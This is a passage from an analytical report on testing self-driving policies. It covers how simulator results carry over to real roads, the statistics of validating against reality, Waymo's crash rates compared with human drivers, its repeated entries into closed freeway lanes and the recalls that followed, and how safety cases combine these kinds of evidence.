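Some rankings carry over between simulators. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) compares NAVSIM v2's method, which scores two 4-second stages, with 8-second closed-loop drives in nuPlan. The two sets of scores correlated strongly, especially for learned planners. But nuPlan is also a simulator, so any error the two share would not lower the correlation.

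*PCLA-Bridge* gives less encouraging results. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues ran eight CARLA-trained policies in three other simulators and measured how far each drove along the route. Adding the distances from the two scenes in each simulator gives these rank correlations:

| Simulators compared | ρ |
|---|---|
| MetaDrive and AWSIM | 0.52 |
| MetaDrive and AlpaSim | 0.55 |
| AWSIM and AlpaSim | 0.08 |

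With eight policies, none of these is clearly different from zero. The simulators also used different scenes, and one policy covered 163 metres in one AWSIM scene and 24 in the other. AlpaSim supplied no lidar data, which put four of the policies at a disadvantage. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the change in the policies' order came from the simulators themselves.

In the model-car experiment, simulation reversed the real-world ranking of the two systems at the bend. In reality, the camera network failed in none of its 5 runs, while the other system failed in 4 of 8. In simulation, the camera network failed every time and the other system never failed. The simulated images harmed only the system that used a camera, so the simulation's errors did not cancel out when the two systems were compared.

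Simulated tests could also skew comparisons between imitation and reward training. Many reward-trained policies have practised in the kind of simulator used to test them, so its errors could favour them, and their lead might shrink on real roads.

### What would make a simulator adequate for rare scenarios

Researchers seldom check simulators against safety outcomes. Of the 235 peer-reviewed studies in the 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 132 made a direct or matched comparison between simulation and reality, but only 34 reported outcomes such as collisions or near misses. Sixty-one used measures from at least two of four areas (sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety), and 13 reported no evaluation. The review excludes industry reports, so companies may check their simulators more often than these researchers did.

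The evidence needed depends on how testers use the simulator. If they only want to find failures, false alarms waste time but the real failures are still worth fixing. Estimating a failure probability is much more demanding:

real failure probability = simulated failure probability − P(fails only in simulation) + P(fails only in reality)

Suppose a policy fails once in a million simulated drives, and every one of those failures would also happen in reality. If the simulator also misses a real failure once in 100,000 drives, the true rate is 11 in a million. To show with 95 per cent confidence that such misses occur less than once in a million drives, a tester would need to run about 3 million random drives both in reality and in simulation, with no misses. That would require much of the road testing that simulation was supposed to replace.

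Testers therefore have to choose their paired tests deliberately. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend reporting the full table of passes and failures, and separating routine scenarios from those near the pass mark. An invented set of 200 pairs shows why overall agreement is not enough:

| | Passes in reality | Fails in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 180 | 6 |
| Fails in simulation | 10 | 4 |

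The two tests agree in 92 per cent of cases, but the simulator missed 6 of the 10 real failures. To show that it misses fewer than 5 per cent, a tester would need about 60 real failures, and the simulator would have to reproduce all of them. Engineers can stage some of these failures on a track with dummy pedestrians, or by inserting virtual pedestrians into real sensor data. But staged failures are not a random sample of what happens on roads, so the result applies only to situations like the staged ones.

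Where a full test is too dangerous, engineers can check its parts. They might measure how far away the policy detects a pedestrian at dusk, how quickly the car brakes on a wet road and how drivers respond when a car stops suddenly. They also need to check how the parts interact, because a late detection may be harmless on a dry road but cause a crash on a wet one. They can do this by repeating the simulation with a plausible range of values for grip, delay and image quality. If the outcome changes within that range, the result is inconclusive and the scenario is a good candidate for a physical test.

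Another approach uses simulated drives to make a small set of real drives more informative. The review gives Sim2Val as an example, which uses a statistical technique called control variates:

estimate = real average + b × (average of all simulated drives − average of the simulated drives paired with real ones)

If the correlation between paired real and simulated results is r, adding simulated drives can reduce the variance of the estimate by at most a fraction r². NVIDIA says that adding AlpaSim drives cut the variance of important real-world measures by up to 83 per cent, which would require a correlation of at least 0.91 with this technique. The method suits common measures such as lane position. If none of the real drives contains a crash, the correlation for crashes can't be estimated, and the simulated drives add nothing to the crash estimate.

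The United Nations guidelines on testing automated driving, as the review describes them, recommend comparing virtual and physical tests and justifying any conclusion that goes beyond the conditions compared. Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme, also combines virtual tests with physical checks. However, its procedure allows idealised perception, so a pass does not show that the car would detect a pedestrian in poor light.

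Earlier comparisons may also stop applying when developers retrain the policy or update the simulator. A retrained network may rely on different parts of the image, so testers need to work out which paired tests to repeat.

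## What vehicles on public roads show

Records from cars on public roads are free of simulator errors because the sensor data, tyres and other drivers are real. But these records describe a whole system, including its sensors, maps and remote staff, and companies publish little about the learned policy inside it. Waymo's record is large enough to compare with human driving, and it includes a well-documented failure that happened repeatedly.

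### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver. On its safety data page, Waymo lists 92 million of these in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. It counts its cars' crashes, regardless of fault, and compares the total with the number average human drivers would have over the same distance in those areas.

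The human benchmark is partly an estimate. Many crashes involving human drivers are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. EVwire, a trade newsletter, therefore calls the result a modelled comparison, though it notes that the method is peer-reviewed and that anyone can download the crash data.

Waymo reports an 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes, or 841 crashes avoided, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Dividing 841 by 0.82 gives about 1,030 injury crashes expected at the human rate.

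| Type of crash | Reduction | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 82% | 1,026 | 185 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 82% | 435 | 78 |
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 58 | 3 |

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction in injury crashes is about 79 to 85 per cent, based on 185 crashes. For serious injuries, the interval is wider, about 85 to 99 per cent, because it is based on only three crashes. Neither interval accounts for errors in the benchmark. But the estimated human injury rate would have to be 5.5 times too high to cancel the whole difference, so a moderate error in the adjustment for unreported crashes would not change the conclusion.

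The reduction varies a lot between types of crash. An earlier edition of the page, in which Waymo had fewer miles to analyse, sorted crashes into 11 types. Five of the types for injury crashes were:

| Type of injury crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's cars | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 198 | 8 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 76 | 44 | 42% |
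| Between vehicles side by side | 34 | 8 | 76% |
| Single vehicle | 34 | 2 | 94% |
| Secondary crash | 25 | 8 | 68% |

Intersection crashes make up almost two-thirds of the crashes avoided in these five rows. Without them, the combined reduction falls from 81 to 63 per cent. The overall figure may therefore overstate the benefit on freeways, which have no ordinary intersections. Another earlier edition of Waymo's page describes the human benchmarks as covering surface streets, which would make them a poor guide to freeway safety in any case.

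### What outside researchers found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 per cent, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. That rate and mileage imply about 64 Waymo crashes, so chance alone gives a range of about 60 to 76 per cent for the reduction.

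The IIHS result supports the claim that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, but CarScoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception. Austin accounts for only 8 per cent of the miles in Waymo's own analysis, so a poor result there would barely change the overall figure. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, is more sceptical of the study and points out that data on automated driving are much harder to sort through than human crash records.

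The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes from part of 2025. The crash most clearly Waymo's fault was caused by a mechanical failure, when a front wheel came off in Austin. Crash counts that ignore fault therefore include crashes that a better driving policy could not have prevented. They also include some that another driver caused but a more cautious policy might have avoided.

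Another limitation is that Waymo decides where its cars drive. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Waymo can also withdraw its cars from a type of road they handle badly, as it has done twice on freeways. That makes the service safer, but it means the crash rate reflects these decisions as well as the quality of the driving.

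### Repeated entries into closed freeway lanes

In 2026, Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes or work zones at least 24 times. Waymo described the first 13 cases in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. Rivers (2026) reports the other 11 in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, citing a later recall report.

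| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In Phoenix, cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned work zones six times |
| From 20 April | Waymo's Field Safety Committee reviews the entries and restricts freeway driving until operational changes are in place |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | The committee restricts freeway driving again |
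| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software, and freeway rides start again from 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Cars enter closed lanes eight more times |
| 9 November | Cars enter closed lanes three more times |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 20 November | Waymo announces a new recall over closed lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles |

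California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cited two recent incidents as grounds for the ban. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. In Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), a DMV spokesperson called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering zones where people were working. The spokesperson also told KQED that the incidents came after restrictions and corrective actions.

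Waymo replied that the construction zone encounters on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions. It also paused freeway rides in its other markets. It had been offering freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The cars continued to operate on city streets. At the end of November, Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on a permanent fix.

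The cars entered closures again in the autumn, but the June update may still have reduced the share of closures they entered compared with the spring. Checking this would require the number of closures they passed correctly in each period, and the recall report for the first 13 entries gives no such count.

### Reconstructing the entries of 18 May

The recall report describes the first decision on 18 May. Each car drove between cones into the closed lane next to its own. Waymo says the system gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, did not recognise the work zone, or both. It does not specify which explanation applies to which car, and the report's separate field for the cause of the defect is blank.

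SFist (2026) quotes a post by Elliot Slade, who was riding in a Waymo car in the Bay Area when it came to a closed stretch of freeway. Slade says the car sped up to highway speed among construction trucks and police chased it. Slade posted a video in the same week as the seven entries, so this was probably one of the seven cars, but neither source confirms it.

| Stage | Basis |
|---|---|
| The car drives between cones into a closed lane | Documented in the recall report |
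| It continues at speed inside the work zone | Part of the defect as Waymo defines it, and described by the passenger |
| Police follow it | Passenger's account only |
| It enters because it is avoiding another hazard | One of Waymo's two explanations, not tied to a particular car |
| A fault in the policy's training leads to the choice | Inference, with no public evidence |

Entering the lane was the early mistake, and continuing at speed was a failure to recover from it. Waymo's new software addresses both. To keep cars out, it recognises work zones better and gives them more priority over other hazards. If a car enters anyway, the software slows it when it detects that it may be in a work zone, and improves its response to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also enabled its remote staff to help more.

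The remedy suggests that the old software did not reliably slow down inside a closure, though the report does not state this directly. A test that scored only the decision to enter would have missed this second fault. A tester could find it by placing the car just inside the cones and letting it drive on, as in the recovery tests that start the car out of position.

Several training faults could produce the same behaviour. A reward formula might penalise closeness to other vehicles but have no term for closed lanes. The recordings of human driving might contain too few lane closures, or engineers might have ranked the hazards badly in a hand-written rule. Nothing in the recall report indicates which of these was responsible.

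### How a low crash rate and a repeated failure can both be true

The crash analysis counts injuries per mile over all driving, so an entry into a closed lane affects the result only if someone gets hurt. Even if each of the first 13 entries had caused an injury crash, Waymo's total would have risen from about 185 to 198, and the reduction would have fallen only from 82 to 81 per cent.

The DMV was concerned instead with the risk to people in a work zone when a Waymo car approaches. That risk depends on how often the car enters the closure and how often an entry hurts someone. Twenty-four entries would mean a failure rate of 1 per cent if the cars had met 2,400 closures, but 0.01 per cent if they had met 240,000. The published crash analysis does not distinguish between these possibilities, and a fair comparison would also require knowing how often human drivers enter closed lanes.

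Rivers reports no collisions or injuries in the 11 autumn entries, but this is only weak evidence that the entries were harmless. If the entries were independent, the chance of an injury per entry could still be as high as 24 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

The entries were probably not independent, because cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake when they meet the same layout. The first 13 happened on three days. Human drivers differ from one another, so a confusing row of cones may mislead only some of them, but it can mislead one robotaxi after another. An average over many miles is therefore less reassuring, since a single unusual closure can lead to several failures before the company reacts.

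### Failures after a correct first decision

In other recalls, cars responded correctly at first and then made a mistake. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that cars stopping for a school bus sometimes set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. One of the two recalls in November 2026 concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo had fixed that fault in software before it filed the recall, according to Rivers.

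In both cases, a test on the frame where the car stopped would have recorded a correct action. The car failed later, when it had to keep waiting even though the road ahead may have looked clear.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that on faster roads, Waymo's cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that they might not be able to cross. Better detection alone would not have solved this problem, because the cars had already detected the hazard.

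Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, had a more serious failure of this kind. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but also hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and the company recalled 950 vehicles in November. Cruise told the regulator that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car tried to leave the traffic lane when it should have stayed still.

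The software had wrongly classified the crash as a minor side collision, and its second decision, to pull over, would have been sensible after one. The incident is a severe example of why testers need to continue a drive after the first error, even if that error is a crash. Many simulated tests end at the first collision, so they could not have revealed the fault.

Cruise's record is not enough to rank the two companies' policies, because the companies used different cars, sensors and software, and one incident is not enough to establish a rate.

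### What companies disclose about training

Public data cannot show whether imitation or reward training produced Waymo's low crash rate, or whether either caused its cars to enter closed lanes. The recall report on work zones names the "5th Generation Automated Driving System" as the defective component. It does not specify which parts of that system are learned or how Waymo trained them.

Waymo's research indicates some of the methods it has explored. ChauffeurNet added penalties to imitation, and Lu and colleagues combined imitation with rewards. But these papers do not show that either method controls Waymo's cars on the road, and the company has changed its software many times since.

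*Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Waymo also prepared for freeways by generating synthetic scenarios, varying its own car's behaviour, the actions of others and the environment to produce training examples. An expert can label such scenarios or a reward formula can score them, so they can serve either kind of training.

According to the same article, Waymo worked with the California Highway Patrol on protocols for driverless cars on freeways. This work did not prevent the incident with the patrol vehicles on 6 November. It is unclear whether the protocols covered officers holding back traffic.

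Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes ten principles behind the company's AI and presents its safety data as validating them. The data are good evidence that the complete system crashes less often than people do, but they can't validate each principle separately. For example, the first principle is that cameras need support from other sensors. To validate it with these data, Waymo would need a matching fleet that follows the other nine principles but drives with cameras alone, and it has none. Any claim that a particular training method made the cars safe has the same problem.

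Some developers describe their training in much more detail. Goff and colleagues at comma.ai explain how they trained their policy in a world model and what corrected it there. But comma.ai's openpilot is a driver-assistance system, and the person supervising it can prevent crashes, so its road record would measure the person and the policy together. The reward-trained planners in the earlier simulator comparisons, such as TerraZero, have detailed training descriptions but no comparable driverless record.

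A company could learn more by running two versions of its policy, identical except for their training, on the same roads in the same months. At Waymo's current rate of about 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, each version would have to drive roughly 520 million miles to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 20 per cent difference in that rate. Hard braking, requests for remote help and wrong responses to closures happen more often, so they could reveal a difference sooner, although a change in one of these does not guarantee a change in injuries.

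### Combining the evidence in a safety case

No single kind of test is enough, so developers can combine results from several in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They divide this main claim into smaller ones and give evidence for each. They also state their assumptions, such as the roads and weather in which the car will operate, so that a reviewer can challenge them.

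Road testing before launch can provide only part of the evidence that a self-driving car is safe. California requires developers of light vehicles to complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before they apply to deploy, according to Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. If a car had no injury crashes in 50,000 driverless miles, its true injury-crash rate could still be about 60 per million miles, or 16 times the human rate in Waymo's analysis. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* also describes stricter readiness criteria for permits and broader data reporting.

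Waymo's process for entering new areas includes closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The following excerpt from a safety case for freeway work zones is invented.

| Claim | Main evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The car knows about planned closures | Comparison of its map with road agencies' schedules | Crews start early or move the closure |
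| It recognises cones and signs | Track tests at night and in rain, and recorded road data | Layouts that the tests did not include |
| It stays out even when avoiding another hazard | Simulation of many combinations of closures and traffic | Simulated drivers or images that differ from real ones |
| If it enters, it slows down and gets help | Track tests that start inside the closure | Delays in reaching remote staff |
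| The company notices failures and withdraws the cars | Incident records and practice drills | Several cars fail before anyone responds |

The third row depends on the simulator being accurate for that situation, so the developer would need to repeat some of the simulated combinations on a track. The fourth row is necessary because evidence for the first three can never rule out every entry.

A safety case also has to change when road evidence contradicts it. An entry into a closed lane in October, after a software update meant to prevent such entries, would mean that at least one of the first three claims was false in that situation. Before returning the cars to freeways, the developer would have to find out which one, and whether the same weakness affects other claims. California's ban stays in force until Waymo demonstrates that its corrective actions work. Figures for how many closures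 the new software encountered, how many it entered and what it did after entering would be much stronger evidence that they work than another few million miles without an injury.
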